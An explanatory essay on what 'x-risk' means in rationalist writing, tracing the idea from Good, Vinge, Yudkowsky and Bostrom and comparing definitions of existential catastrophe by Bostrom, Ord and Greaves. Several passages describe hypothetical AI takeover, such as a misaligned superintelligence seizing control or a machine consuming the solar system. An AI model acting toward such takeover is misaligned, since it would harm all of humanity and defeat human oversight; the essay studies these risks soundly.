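# What "x-risk" means in rationalist writing, and how the term is applied to an intelligence explosion

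## Where the term comes from and who uses it

"X-risk" is short for existential risk. On LessWrong, an internet forum about clear thinking and artificial intelligence (AI), "AI x-risk" means the risk that AI will cause human extinction, or will leave people alive but permanently unable to achieve most of what humanity could have. Writers there usually imagine this happening through an intelligence explosion, a hypothesised feedback loop in which AI improves AI research, so that AI capability grows faster and faster.

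In the sense used here, an existential risk always threatens humanity as a whole. LessWrong's entry on the term gives human extinction and permanent global totalitarianism as two examples of outcomes bad enough to qualify. Everyday English uses the term more loosely. The examples in Wiktionary's *existential risk* entry include a software developer writing about the two Boeing 737 Max crashes and an investor writing about Tesla in March 2020. A carmaker can face an existential risk in this looser sense and go bankrupt without much effect on the rest of the world.

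### Superintelligence, misaligned AI and takeoff

Superintelligence means AI that far surpasses humans at practically all intellectual work. A program that beats every human at chess, or even at proving theorems, does not qualify unless it is also far better than humans at engineering, planning, persuasion and most other things people do with their minds.

Misaligned AI is AI that pursues goals its makers and users did not intend. It need not be hostile, and it may be extremely skilled. A system that tries to do what its makers want but fails for lack of skill is incompetent rather than misaligned. "Alignment" means both the research problem of making AI pursue the intended goals and success at solving it. In older rationalist writing, "Friendly AI" means much the same thing.

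Takeoff is the transition from roughly human-level AI to superintelligence. People call it fast or slow depending on how long it takes, but "fast" can mean hours to one writer and a year to another. "Slow" usually means years or decades. An intelligence explosion is one proposed mechanism for a takeoff, though writers often use the two terms interchangeably. LessWrong slang for a very fast takeoff is "FOOM".

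### The rationalist community

The people who popularized these terms call themselves rationalists. They belong to a movement that grew up around a few blogs in the 2000s, and the name has no connection with the rationalism of Descartes. Its members wanted to reason better, mainly by using probability theory and learning about the errors that psychologists had catalogued in human judgment. The central figure is Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI. Between 2006 and 2009 he published a very long series of essays, now known as the Sequences, at first on the blog Overcoming Bias, and in 2009 he founded LessWrong. The blog Slate Star Codex followed in 2013, and its successor, Astral Codex Ten, in 2021. Yudkowsky also wrote a popular piece of Harry Potter fan fiction whose hero reasons like a scientist. In a 2013 survey of LessWrong users, a quarter had found the site through it.

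Rationalist writers worried about AI from the start. Yudkowsky's research organisation, the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), works on the technical problem of making very capable AI safe, and it is nine years older than LessWrong. It was called the Singularity Institute until 2013, and older posts abbreviate it as SI or SIAI.

The community has no clear boundary, and it shares many members with two related movements, effective altruism and transhumanism. Effective altruists try to work out, with evidence and argument, how to do the most good with their money and careers; some fund malaria prevention or campaign for farmed animals and take little interest in AI. Transhumanists hold that people should use technology to escape biological limits such as ageing. The philosopher Nick Bostrom set up the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005 and directed it until it closed.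 The institute shared an office with the Centre for Effective Altruism and gave x-risk researchers a base at a university. Oxford closed it on 16 April 2024, after what the institute described as mounting administrative trouble with the philosophy faculty.

SJ Beard and Émile Torres describe a first wave of existential-risk research that was transhumanist in outlook, and a later one that drew on effective altruism and on longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions. Their history of the field appears in Beard and Hobson's collection *An Anthology of Global Risk* (2024). The vocabulary started in the first wave, several years before LessWrong existed to spread it.

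### The explosion idea, from Good to Yudkowsky

The idea of an intelligence explosion is older than these institutions. Irving John Good, a British statistician who had worked with Alan Turing on wartime codebreaking, described it in a 1965 paper, *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine*. He imagined a machine that could surpass the cleverest person at every intellectual activity. Because designing machines is one of those activities, such a machine could design better ones, and Good concluded that an "intelligence explosion" would follow and leave human intelligence far behind. He thought it more likely than not that someone would build the first ultraintelligent machine before the end of the twentieth century.

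Most of the paper is about other subjects. Good believed that designing an ultra-intelligent machine would require a better understanding of the brain, so he devoted much of his effort to a theory of how groups of neurons store memory and meaning. Readers who come to the paper from LessWrong may also be surprised that he argued for building the machine soon. The online library organism.earth opens its collection of his quotations with "The survival of man depends on the early construction of an ultra-intelligent machine". He did see that control might be a problem, and wrote that the machine would be the last invention people need ever make, provided it was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

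The mathematician and novelist Vernor Vinge gave the idea a second name, the "singularity", in a 1983 magazine piece and a widely read 1993 essay. He meant a point at which minds greater than human ones would take control of events, and beyond which people could no longer foresee what would happen. In the 1993 essay, Vinge described this as the end of the human era and said he would be surprised if it came before 2005 or after 2030.

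The Singularity Institute took its original name from Vinge's word, and from 2006 to 2012 it ran an annual Singularity Summit. Yudkowsky became dissatisfied with the term. In 2007 he argued that people were using it for incompatible ideas: Good's sudden upswing driven by self-improving machines, Vinge's horizon of prediction, and the inventor Ray Kurzweil's smooth extrapolation of technological trends. Rationalists worry about Good's version, the feedback loop. Yudkowsky added an emphasis on goals. By 2001 he had written a long document on "Friendly AI", about how to design a self-improving machine that would remain benevolent, which made Good's proviso about docility the main problem.

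### Bostrom's paper of 2002

The technical term "existential risk" comes from Bostrom, who was then in the philosophy department at Yale. An early version of his paper was presented in Palo Alto in April 2001, at a gathering of the Foresight Institute, an organisation concerned with nanotechnology. The published version, *Existential Risks* (Bostrom, 2002), sorts risks by how many people they affect and how badly, and reserves the term for those that threaten all of humanity and allow no recovery.

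Bostrom's list of existential risks included AI from the start. He ranked the ways intelligent life might suddenly go extinct, roughly by how likely he thought they were. "Badly programmed superintelligence" came fourth, after deliberate misuse of nanotechnology, nuclear war, and the possibility that we live in a computer simulation and someone shuts it down. Engineered viruses and asteroids ranked lower. His example was a machine that, asked to solve a mathematical problem, turns all the matter in the solar system into a giant calculator and kills the person who asked. He referred readers to Yudkowsky's document on Friendly AI for further analysis.

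Elsewhere in the paper, Bostrom also described a runaway feedback loop. An "upload", a human mind copied into a computer, finds ways to make itself smarter, and each version is better than the last at designing the next. If this happened suddenly, one upload might end up far ahead of everyone else and shape the whole future to its own preferences. Bostrom did not use Good's phrase for this or include Good among the paper's hundred or so references. Still, the paper that introduced the term already contained both ideas that "AI x-risk" now joins, a self-accelerating growth of intelligence and a permanent loss for humanity.

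Bostrom listed superintelligence among the technologies especially worth promoting. He argued that it could help against other dangers, above all nanotechnology, and that humanity would have to face the dangers of superintelligence itself at some point anyway. In this respect he was closer to Good than to most of the people who later adopted his vocabulary.

### How "existential risk" became "x-risk"

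For some years the readers of this literature were few and mostly knew one another. LessWrong's contributors trace the site's interest in the subject to another early paper by Bostrom, *Astronomical Waste* (2003), on the value of the lives that a spacefaring civilisation could contain. In June 2006, Yudkowsky emailed several AI and transhumanist mailing lists two draft chapters for *Global Catastrophic Risks*, a book that Bostrom was editing (Yudkowsky, *Two draft papers*, 2006). One was about AI and existential risk, and the other was about biases that distort people's judgment of such risks. These became LessWrong's two main subjects. The AI chapter used the work of Bill Hibbard, an AI researcher, as an example of technical failure. Hibbard soon objected in *Reply to AIRisk* (2006), where he accused Yudkowsky of confusing a general framework for AI with one particular algorithm.

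The earliest use of the abbreviation in Word Spy's *x-risk* entry, part of an online dictionary of new words, is a headline of 8 September 2007 from the website of the Institute for Ethics and Emerging Technologies (IEET), a transhumanist think tank that Bostrom had co-founded. IEET's *Bostrom talk on X-Risk and AI transcribed* (2007) is a transcript of a talk he gave at the 2006 Singularity Summit. Bostrom says "existential risk" throughout the talk, and only the headline uses the short form. The headline doesn't explain it, which suggests that the site's readers already knew it and that it was probably in use slightly before then. Bostrom's 2002 paper marks the box for existential risks in its diagram with an X, but Wiktionary's *x-risk* entry treats the word simply as a shortening, and the X may be a coincidence.

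The same talk contains an early distinction between rapid and softer takeoffs. Bostrom said that a badly programmed superintelligence was easiest to picture as a threat if the takeoff was very rapid, but that it could also be a threat in a softer one.

By the early 2010s "x-risk" was ordinary LessWrong vocabulary. On 13 November 2012 Luke Muehlhauser, then head of the Singularity Institute, published a post there titled "How can I reduce existential risk from AI?". He put "x-risk" in quotation marks in one sentence, as a word some readers might not know, but used it without them in another, where he supposed that AI was "the most pressing x-risk". Not everyone on the site agreed with that ranking. An earlier LessWrong post, *Other Existential Risks*, had argued that unsafe AI was only one such risk among several. Another, *against “AI risk”*, asked why the institute and the site paid so much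 attention to an "AI-FOOM disaster" and so little to biotechnology, nanotechnology or highly destructive wars. For these writers "x-risk" meant the whole category of existential risks, and anyone who ranked AI first had to argue for it.

### From a small circle to general use

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) brought the AI part of the subject to a much larger public. That same year Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, told *The Chronicle of Higher Education* that he was looking for ways to advance the "X-risk ecosystem". By then he had helped found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute, and was giving about $500,000 a year to research. The term reached effective altruism at about the same time. In August 2015 Dylan Matthews reported in *Vox* that talk of "X-risks" had dominated a conference of effective altruists at Google.

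In 2020 Toby Ord, a philosopher at the Future of Humanity Institute, published *The Precipice*, a book for general readers about existential risks of every kind, from asteroids to AI. In May 2023 the Center for AI Safety, a San Francisco non-profit, released a one-sentence statement to ask the world to treat the risk of extinction from AI as a priority alongside pandemics and nuclear war. Hundreds of researchers signed it, as did the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic. The statement uses "extinction" where a LessWrong writer might have used "existential catastrophe", which made it easier for outsiders to understand but also narrowed the claim.

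The short form reached general use in the autumn of 2026, after a public warning from Anthropic. On 9 September, Scribner's *Here's how AI could kill us all* (2026) explained "p(doom)", insiders' slang for the probability that AI ends in disaster, to readers of the news site Axios. A day later, Benthall's *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)* (2026) noted wearily that "AI X-risk" was in the news again. Benthall took his title from a phrase by Samuel Marks, an Anthropic researcher, and asked what outcome could be similar to extinction, a question to which long-standing LessWrong readers would have had several answers. Two weeks later, the Associated Press' *A Look at AI Doomsday Scenarios* (2026) reported that the debate had intensified since several executives endorsed slowing the technology down.

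The mathematician Timothy Gowers (2026), in *How worried should we be about extinction risk from AI?*, wrote in October that x-risk had "suddenly" become a hot topic while he was still drafting his post about it. Gowers is not a rationalist, and until recently climate change had worried him more. He introduces "x-risk" as the usual name for the possibility that AI kills everyone and says he will use it only for that, which excludes extinction from other causes and any future in which people survive. Word Spy likewise defines an x-risk as a danger that could lead to human extinction. Neither definition covers the permanent totalitarianism in LessWrong's entry or Bostrom's scenario of an upload with the world at its disposal.

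## What counts as an existential catastrophe

Gowers uses "x-risk" for only half of the definition Bostrom gave in 2002. Bostrom called a risk existential if a bad outcome would either wipe out all intelligent life that originated on Earth or "permanently and drastically curtail its potential". The first half is fairly easy to apply. Most of the philosophical argument since 2002 concerns the second half, specifically what potential is, how much of it must be lost, and how anyone could know that the loss was permanent.

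### The grid of scope and intensity

Bostrom sorted risks by scope and intensity. Scope is the size of the group at risk, which can be one person, a local population, or all of humankind and its successors. Intensity is how badly the outcome would affect each member of the group, and it can be endurable or terminal. People can recover from an endurable outcome or cope with it. A terminal outcome kills them or irreversibly cripples them, leaving little chance of living the life they aspire to. These categories form a grid of six cells. Bostrom filled five with examples and put an X, for existential risk, in the cell for terminal risks to all of humankind and its successors.

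| Scope | Endurable | Terminal |
|---|---|---|
| Personal | A stolen car | A fatal car crash |
| Local | A recession in one country | Genocide |
| Global | Thinning of the ozone layer | X (existential risk) |

A terminal outcome need not be deadly. Severe, permanent brain damage or a life sentence in prison is terminal for one person, and permanent enslavement is terminal for a whole people. The bottom right cell, for global terminal outcomes, can therefore include futures in which humans survive. Endurable outcomes can still be horrific. Bostrom classed a conventional world war and a ten-year Nazi-style empire as global endurable risks because humanity could eventually recover from either. He thought a nuclear exchange between India and Pakistan might be terminal for the cities attacked but would not be existential.

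Ageing is a problem for the grid because it kills everyone everywhere and so looks both global and terminal, although humanity carries on. According to Torres (2015), in *Problems with Defining an Existential Risk*, this problem led Bostrom to add a further scope in a 2008 version, "transgenerational", for risks that affect all the generations that could come to exist as well as the people now alive. Torres objected that the new category mixes up space and time. A harmful mutation that one person passes on to descendants affects a single person today and perhaps thousands over the centuries, so it is personal in space and transgenerational in time. Torres would record space and time separately and call a catastrophe existential if it is global in space, transgenerational in time and terminal in intensity.

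### Three wordings of the definition

Bostrom reworded the definition in a 2013 paper, *Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority*. It defines an existential risk as one that threatens either the "premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life" or a permanent and drastic loss of that life's "potential for desirable future development".

The word "premature" excludes the eventual end that physics makes unavoidable. Bostrom made the same exception in 2002, in a passage about civilisations that exhaust their part of the universe after astronomical stretches of time, but he left it out of his definition.

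"Desirable" is the more important addition. Torres describes a case that the 2002 wording handles badly. Someone uploads the mind of a religious extremist to a computer. The upload copies itself, and the copies make themselves superintelligent, destroy humanity, and build a rich and happy civilisation across the cosmos. Intelligent life from Earth has survived, and it has fulfilled its potential if potential means technology and growth. The 2002 wording therefore doesn't cover this case, even though every human being is killed. Under the 2013 wording, one can reply that this development was not desirable. But people disagree about what is desirable, and Torres sees no fact that could settle the matter. Transhumanists tend to think of potential as becoming posthuman, while an anarcho-primitivist might hold that humanity will fulfil its potential by going back to hunting and gathering.

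Torres tentatively suggests defining the victims as the present population or any future population that "we care about". This definition counts the massacre as a catastrophe but not the gradual evolution of humans into a wiser species. It also depends even more on who is speaking.

Ord (2020), in *The Precipice*, shortened the definition to a risk that threatens "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential". He left out extinction because it obviously destroys potential. He also dropped the words "permanent", "drastic" and "desirable", and replaced "Earth-originating intelligent life" with "humanity". The Oxford philosopher Hilary Greaves (2023), in *Concepts of existential catastrophe*, regards the two definitions as essentially equivalent, since Ord explains elsewhere in the book that he means the loss to be permanent and uses "humanity" as shorthand for something like Bostrom's longer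 phrase. *Two Types of AI Existential Risk* (2024) instead treats Bostrom's wording as broader, covering all sentient beings, and deliberately keeps to "humanity". Greaves's reading seems better supported, because it rests on Ord's own explanation and Bostrom's phrase refers to intelligence, not sentience.

Rationalist usage follows Bostrom here. LessWrong's entry quotes a Future of Humanity Institute FAQ, according to which it would not necessarily be an existential catastrophe if humans evolved into another species or replaced themselves with intelligent machines. It might be one if these successors had much worse lives.

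### Bangs, crunches, shrieks and whimpers

In 2002 Bostrom also divided existential risks into four classes, with names inspired by T. S. Eliot's line about the world ending "not with a bang but a whimper". He defined three of them in terms of posthumanity, by which he meant a society of technologically enhanced beings with far greater abilities and much longer lives than ours.

- A **bang** is a relatively sudden extinction, accidental or deliberate. A terrorist might release an engineered virus that spreads for a long time before it kills.
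- In a **crunch**, human life continues but never reaches posthumanity. Civilisation might collapse and be unable to rebuild because earlier generations had used up the coal, oil and ores that were easy to reach.
- In a **shriek**, some form of posthumanity arrives, but it is an extremely narrow band of what was possible and desirable. Bostrom's examples include an intolerant world government that allows only a few of the good things a posthuman world could contain.
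- In a **whimper**, a posthuman civilisation develops in a direction that gradually and irrevocably destroys nearly everything we value. Competition might do this, if beings who spend any time on play or other unproductive "hobbies" keep losing ground to beings who never do.

These classes set a high standard for the future. A world that stayed at the level of 2002 for good, however peacefully, would count as a crunch, and Bostrom accepted that without technology humanity therefore has no chance of avoiding an existential disaster. The word "desirable" also caused him difficulty. If a desirable posthuman world must include as many as possible of the people alive now, even a smooth transition eighty years later would be a shriek unless medicine had kept those people alive. On the same view, the 150,000 deaths each day would already be part of a disaster in progress. Bostrom noted this and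 left the underlying question of value open.

Superintelligence appears in or around all four classes. The machine that turns the solar system into a calculator is a bang. A footnote to the crunches considers a badly programmed superintelligence that holds humanity back indefinitely. Bostrom doubted that this belonged there, since the machine would have to be too limited to count as posthuman itself, and otherwise the case would be a shriek. (The footnote actually has "whimper" where the context calls for "crunch", apparently a slip.)

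The shrieks include three cases. In the first, a self-improving upload imposes its preferences on everyone. In the second, a flawed superintelligence takes over and carries out mistaken goals. In the third, a small group controls the first superintelligence, chooses its goals, and uses it to rule the world. The third case doesn't require a technical failure, because the machine may do exactly what its owners want.

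The whimpers involve superintelligence less directly. In an appendix, Bostrom argued that uploads and machine intelligences could copy themselves almost instantly, which would make evolution much faster than among humans and might drive out the beings who still cared about what we value. Preventing this could require a "singleton", a single independent agent at the highest level of organisation, such as a democratic world government or a friendly superintelligence. Bostrom gave almost no credence to a conventional war between humans and robots of roughly human ability, the version familiar from films.

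Bostrom's 2013 paper replaced the four classes with four new ones, defined in relation to "technological maturity", the stage at which a civilisation's economic productivity and control over nature are close to the feasible maximum. In *human extinction*, humanity dies out before reaching this stage. In *permanent stagnation*, humanity survives but never reaches it. In *flawed realization*, humanity reaches maturity, but in a way that is dismally and irremediably flawed. In *subsequent ruination*, humanity reaches maturity with good prospects but later ruins those prospects.

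The new classes correspond roughly to the old ones, though extinction no longer has to be sudden. Stagnation includes "plateauing", in which progress levels off, perhaps somewhat above today's level. Ord uses a simpler division into extinction, unrecoverable collapse (a world without civilisation), and unrecoverable dystopia (a civilisation stuck in a form with little or no value).

### Greaves's candidate definitions

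All these definitions depend on the word "potential", but none of them explains exactly what it means. Greaves looks for cases that each possible definition gets wrong. A useful test for all of them is a world dictatorship that may or may not last. *Existential Risk and Existential Hope* (Cotton-Barratt and Ord, 2015) had used such a case against Bostrom's definition. In Greaves's version, a totalitarian regime takes over the world. Its structure and advanced technology make it highly likely to last until humanity dies out, but there is about a 1 percent chance that people will overthrow it.

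The simplest definition would be the **extinction of the human species**, but it includes too much. Humans will eventually die out whatever they do, if only because the universe will run down. *Homo sapiens* might also disappear by evolving into something else, which Greaves does not consider a loss in itself. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) similarly distinguishes the disappearance of a species from the destruction of its future, and classes human extinction as existential only on the assumption that it would destroy that future. The extinction definition also excludes the dictatorship, since its subjects are alive.

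**Premature extinction of Earth-originating, intelligent, sentient life.** This definition fixes both faults, but it still leaves out a nuclear war that permanently reduces the survivors to subsistence farming, and climate change that permanently shrinks the number of people the Earth can support. *Beyond Existential Risk* (2026) adds an AI case in which a misaligned superintelligence takes control of the future and preserves humans much as humans preserve giant pandas.

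Defining an existential catastrophe as human extinction either leaves out a permanent dictatorship or, if humanity later dies out under it, identifies the wrong event as the catastrophe. Cotton-Barratt and Ord imagine an inescapable regime that lasts for thousands of years, until a supervolcano erupts, harvests fail for decades and everyone starves. Under an extinction definition, the eruption is the existential catastrophe, although most of the damage happened when the regime took power.

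Greaves also points out that some people do not think extinction would be very bad. Some of them give little moral weight to people who will never exist, and others think humans harm animals so much that the world would be better without humans. People with these views may still want a word for permanent tyranny. For the rest of her paper, Greaves assumes that early extinction would be enormously bad and looks for a definition that covers anything about as bad or worse.

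**Loss of value, judged afterwards.** Under this definition, an event is an existential catastrophe if it actually causes the loss of a large fraction of the value of humanity's future. Greaves measures that value against a baseline in which humanity dies out immediately and painlessly. In the dictatorship example, nobody can know at the time whether the takeover is an existential catastrophe. The probability that it is one is about 99 percent, but if the regime falls early, the takeover never was one.

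The harder case for this definition is a kind act with terrible distant effects. Someone helps a stranger across the road. The small delay changes who meets whom and which children are born, and a century later someone who would otherwise not have existed sets up a permanent tyranny. Under the definition, helping the stranger was an existential catastrophe. Greaves finds this "arguably a little strange" but not clearly wrong, since nobody could have foreseen it and nobody should spend money on preventing people from crossing roads. Counting only the harm within the event itself would exclude this case, but it would also exclude nearly every real example, because most of the harm from an early extinction or a permanent tyranny occurs in the centuries that follow.

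**Loss of expected value.** Expected value is the average value of all the possible futures, weighted by how probable each one is. Cotton-Barratt and Ord proposed to define an existential catastrophe as an event that causes the loss of a large fraction of it. Greaves states the condition more exactly. If V₀ is the expected value of the future as things stand, V_C the expected value given the event, and V_X the expected value if humanity went extinct at once, then the event is an existential catastrophe when

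V₀ − V_C > α (V₀ − V_X)

where α is a large fraction. Suppose, for illustration, that humanity's present prospects are worth 100 units, extinction is worth 0, and a dictatorship that never falls is worth 5. Suppose too that overthrowing it would restore the original 100. With a 1 percent chance of escape, the takeover leaves an expected value of 5.95 units, a loss of about 94 percent. With a 10 percent chance it leaves 14.5 units, so the takeover counts as an existential catastrophe if α is 50 percent but not if α is 90 percent. With an even chance of escape it counts on neither setting.

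This definition can be applied while the regime is still in power. If people do overthrow it, Cotton-Barratt and Ord call the escape an "existential eucatastrophe", after J. R. R. Tolkien's word for the sudden happy turn in a fairy tale. They also call the loss of the last hope of escape a second existential catastrophe. That label seems to fit only if life under the regime is worth almost nothing. With the numbers above, losing that hope lowers expected value from 5.95 to 5, which is bad but hardly the loss of a large fraction.

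Expected value requires probabilities, and Greaves spends much of the paper on whose probabilities to use. They cannot simply be people's beliefs after the event, because extinction leaves nobody to hold beliefs, and the subjects of a permanent dictatorship might still believe that freedom was near. In her example "Secret lock-in", a regime has used AI to make itself impossible to overthrow, but only its inner circle knows. The public has good reason to hope until it learns the truth. Intuitively, the catastrophe was the takeover, not the public's later discovery of it.

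The obvious calculation instead counts the discovery itself as an existential catastrophe. Suppose that before the discovery, the evidence gave a 10 percent probability that the regime was permanent. To *condition* on the discovery is to discard every possible world in which it does not happen. The regime is permanent in nearly all the worlds that remain, so the expected value of the future collapses.

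Greaves prefers *counterfactual imaging*, which means working out what would happen in each possible world if the discovery occurred there and that world's past stayed the same. Discovering evidence that a regime is permanent does not make it permanent, so the probability stays at 10 percent, and in the other worlds the evidence is misleading. The discovery therefore barely changes expected value. She does not regard the first answer as disastrous, since it would not lead anyone to spend money on the wrong things, but the second fits better with what people mean by a catastrophe.

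Another option is to use objective chances, as Cotton-Barratt and Ord did. The chance of overthrowing the regime can be nearly zero whether or not anyone knows it. But if physics is deterministic, the chance of what actually happens is always 1 at the level of particles, so this option requires a higher level of description, perhaps the one people use when they discuss coin tosses or the odds of a nuclear war. Greaves sees no obvious way to choose the level and leans towards probabilities based on evidence.

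That choice has an awkward consequence for catastrophes everyone already knows about. If a permanent dictatorship took over in 2010, the evidence available in 2023 already includes it, so learning of it again doesn't lower expectations. She offers the natural reply that the takeover should be judged by the evidence available before it happened.

**Loss of potential.** Greaves turns last to the definitions that most writers use, which are based on loss of potential. If potential means the value of the best future still possible, the dictatorship destroys none, because a 1 percent chance of escape keeps the best futures possible. Under a literal reading, even extinction would destroy none, since a random quantum fluctuation could in principle reassemble humanity atom by atom.

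Potential might instead mean how well things would go if humanity did the best it could from now on, a reading Ord discusses in a note. Greaves objects that many catastrophes, including dictatorships, worry people because they do not expect humanity to do the best it could. The only other reading she considers is that potential means expected value, in which case it would be less confusing to say "expected value".

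Greaves's preferred definition adds the condition that the loss be permanent, requiring a permanent loss of "a large fraction of the expected value of humanity". This excludes a case in which a powerful sadist might create more people this century than humanity could expect to have after the year 2200, torture them all, and die, after which life returned to normal. The loss of expected value could equal that of extinction, but it would be over quickly, and none of the scenarios that worry researchers are like this. "Permanent" has to mean that, as things look at the time of the takeover, prospects are worse for every later period. If it meant that the loss must in fact last for ever, the definition would again exclude a dictatorship that happened to fall, which is the problem that Cotton-Barratt and Ord found in Bostrom's wording.

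The case of the sadist's victims is related to s-risks, or suffering risks, which are risks of suffering on an astronomical scale, far beyond anything that has existed on Earth. A future made up mostly of misery would be both an s-risk come true and an existential catastrophe. Extinction is not an s-risk, because the dead don't suffer. A vast civilisation could also contain astronomical suffering while most of its members flourish, and that might not be an existential catastrophe. Greaves notes that people who give very strong priority to reducing suffering are less likely to think extinction would be bad.

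### A risk is not a catastrophe

An existential risk is the chance of an existential catastrophe, but writers often use "existential risk" for the catastrophe itself as well. A post for the research group Convergence Analysis gives an example from a paper on pandemics by Millett and Snyder-Beattie, who assumed that each pandemic of a certain kind had a one in ten thousand chance "of causing an existential risk". Read literally, this would mean that most of these pandemics carry no risk of extinction. They presumably meant that one in ten thousand would cause extinction, as Beard and colleagues argued in the appendix to their own paper.

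The difference between an existential risk and an existential catastrophe is clearest when the catastrophe turns out to have been impossible. Before the first atomic bomb test, some people worried that the explosion might ignite the atmosphere. Physicists now know that this was impossible, but Bostrom still counts the test as the first man-made existential risk, because a risk depends on what people have reason to believe at the time. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* also points out that a low chance of survival is not the same as extinction.

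Expected-value definitions blur this distinction somewhat. An event that raises the probability of extinction from 1 percent to 96 percent removes most of the expected value of the future, so on Greaves's definition it may already be an existential catastrophe, even though nobody has died.

### How much potential has to go

Ord doesn't require all of humanity's potential to be lost, although his word "destruction" suggests it. A permanent collapse would count even if it left room for some minor kinds of flourishing or a remote chance of recovery. He writes "I leave the thresholds vague" and adds that "the greater part of our potential is gone and very little remains". Those two descriptions suggest rather different amounts, since "the greater part" could be 60 percent, which would leave 40 percent. Convergence Analysis would write "the vast majority" into the definition and use a separate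 term for smaller permanent losses. Greaves suggests 90 percent for α and says 50 percent would also be reasonable. She thinks some vagueness is appropriate because the concept itself is vague.

The number of deaths alone does not determine whether a catastrophe is existential. A plague that killed billions would be a global catastrophe, but it would not be existential if civilisation recovered. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (2025) uses Ord's definition and treats existential risk as a subset of catastrophic risk, for which several million deaths can be enough.

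The more serious question in *Beyond Existential Risk* is why it should matter so much whether a loss is "drastic". In its example, terrorists have weapons that could kill everyone, and the risk of extinction this century is 1 percent. A strong world government would remove the risk, but it would be somewhat authoritarian and would make the future 5 percent less valuable for as long as civilisation lasts. If a free future is worth 100 units, refusing the world government has an expected value of 99 and accepting it has a value of 95. Someone who looked only at existential risk would still accept it, because a 5 percent loss is far below any proposed threshold for a drastic loss.

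Bostrom wrote that the concept of existential catastrophe is most useful if the likely futures fall fairly sharply into very good and very bad ones, and less useful if many lie in between. In the first case, the exact threshold for a catastrophe hardly matters. *Beyond Existential Risk* argues that the world is probably not like that, partly because different groups may divide up the future's resources and use them for very different purposes. A dictator with permanent control could also produce a society anywhere from terrible to excellent.

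### Slow and unnoticed catastrophes

An existential catastrophe can be slow, although the word "catastrophe" makes people think of a war or a plague. In Bostrom's original scheme, only a "bang" had to be sudden, and a "whimper" could take ages. He still thought whimpers deserved early attention, because decisions made soon might start a process that nobody could later stop.

Ord dates an existential catastrophe to the point of no return, as Convergence Analysis explains. If this century's emissions made a climate disaster unavoidable, the existential catastrophe would have happened this century, even if the worst effects came later. He also allows for catastrophes that nobody notices at the time, as might happen with an irrevocable decision to give up further technological progress. Ord compares this to parents choosing not to educate their child, who may be content for years while the damage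 becomes permanent. He also includes dystopias that people want, such as a world that never recognises some serious injustice or one in which humans deliberately replace themselves with machines that cannot feel.

*Two Types of AI Existential Risk* distinguishes decisive catastrophes, such as a sudden takeover by a superintelligence, from accumulative ones, in which many smaller harms weaken society until it can no longer recover. *What Social Media Teaches Us About Accumulative AI Risks* (2026) adds that accumulative harm may build without any single event that reveals the overall process. The two kinds can also overlap, it notes, since accumulated damage may contribute to a later disaster.

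Definitions that refer to an "event" fit such cases poorly. Imagine sixty decisions, each of which permanently removes 5 percent of the remaining expected value. By the end, about 95 percent of the original value is gone. No single decision comes close to Greaves's threshold, so under her definition there is no existential catastrophe unless all sixty decisions count as one event.

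## Why the lost future is given so much weight

Greaves took it for granted that early extinction would be enormously bad. The best-known argument for that view comes from the British philosopher Derek Parfit. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984) he compared three outcomes: peace, a nuclear war that kills 99 percent of the people alive, and a nuclear war that kills everyone. Parfit expected most people to see the biggest difference between peace and the first war. He thought the difference between the two wars was much bigger, because the second would end human history near its beginning. After the first, survivors could rebuild over the following centuries, and humanity might then go on for billions of years.

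### Astronomical waste and maxipok

Bostrom's *Astronomical Waste* (2003) estimates how many lives that future could hold. It assumes that the Virgo Supercluster, the group of galaxies that includes our own, contains about 10¹³ (ten trillion) stars. With very advanced technology, each star might power 10⁴² computer operations per second, and a human brain performs perhaps 10¹⁷. Computers around those stars could therefore run about 10³⁸ human minds at once. If each mind lives for a century, about 10³⁸ possible lives are lost for every century of delay in settling the supercluster. Even if minds cannot run on computers, Bostrom estimates that more than ten trillion possible lives are lost for every second of delay, assuming ten billion biological people could live around each star.

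Bostrom concluded from this that utilitarians, who want the greatest total well-being, should make reducing existential risk "priority number one, two, three and four", ahead of developing technology as fast as possible. Galaxies last for billions of years, while people today could hardly change the date of settlement by more than a few decades. One percent of a billion years is ten million years, so cutting existential risk by one percentage point is worth a delay of over ten million years.

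"Astronomical waste" originally meant the value lost through delay, but later writers mostly use it for the value lost through extinction, which turned out to matter more. The Effective Altruism Forum's entry *Astronomical waste* suggests the term "astronomical stakes" for the second meaning.

In his 2013 paper, Bostrom turned the conclusion into a rule called *maxipok*: when acting for the impartial good, maximise the probability of an "OK outcome", meaning any outcome that avoids existential catastrophe. He presented it as, at best, a rule of thumb. Maxipok doesn't distinguish between a barely acceptable future and a wonderful one.

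### A hundred million lives, or eight million

The 2013 paper also contains a more modest calculation, which leaves out space travel and computer minds. Suppose that a billion people live on Earth at any time, and that this continues for a billion years. That makes 10¹⁸ years of life, or 10¹⁶ lives of a hundred years each. Now suppose someone reduces the risk of losing all this by one millionth of one percentage point, which is 10⁻⁸. The expected gain is

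10¹⁶ × 10⁻⁸ = 10⁸ lives

or a hundred million.

Gowers makes a similar calculation but counts only the eight billion or so people now alive. He writes that if mathematicians could reduce the risk of extinction from AI by 0.1 percent, they would save over eight million lives in expectation. Bostrom's reduction in risk is a hundred thousand times smaller, yet it would save about twelve times as many lives.

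Bostrom gets the larger number by adding up welfare across all lives, so that a happy life counts just as much when trillions of other people are happy too. He gives future lives the same weight as present ones and assumes that humanity, if it survives, will have a long future with lives worth living. He considers it a modest assumption that those lives will be worth living, since most people think present lives are. He also thinks welfare need not add up perfectly. Someone who values diversity, for example, might see progressively less value in each additional life, but the total could still be enormous if some important part of the good kept adding up.

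Discounting future welfare can weaken the argument much more. Suppose that welfare counts for 1 percent less each year. A billion years then have the weight of about one century, and Bostrom's figure of a hundred million lives falls to ten. Utilitarians usually reject this kind of discounting, because a toothache in the year 3000 will hurt as much as one today. Bostrom thought his argument could still hold with a little discounting. That is more plausible for the supercluster, where later populations could be vastly larger, than for a billion people who stay on Earth.

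### If people who never exist lose nothing

Many people doubt that creating happy people is good. On a *person-affecting* view, an outcome is bad only if it is bad for somebody, and people who never exist lose nothing. On this view, extinction is bad because of what it does to the living.

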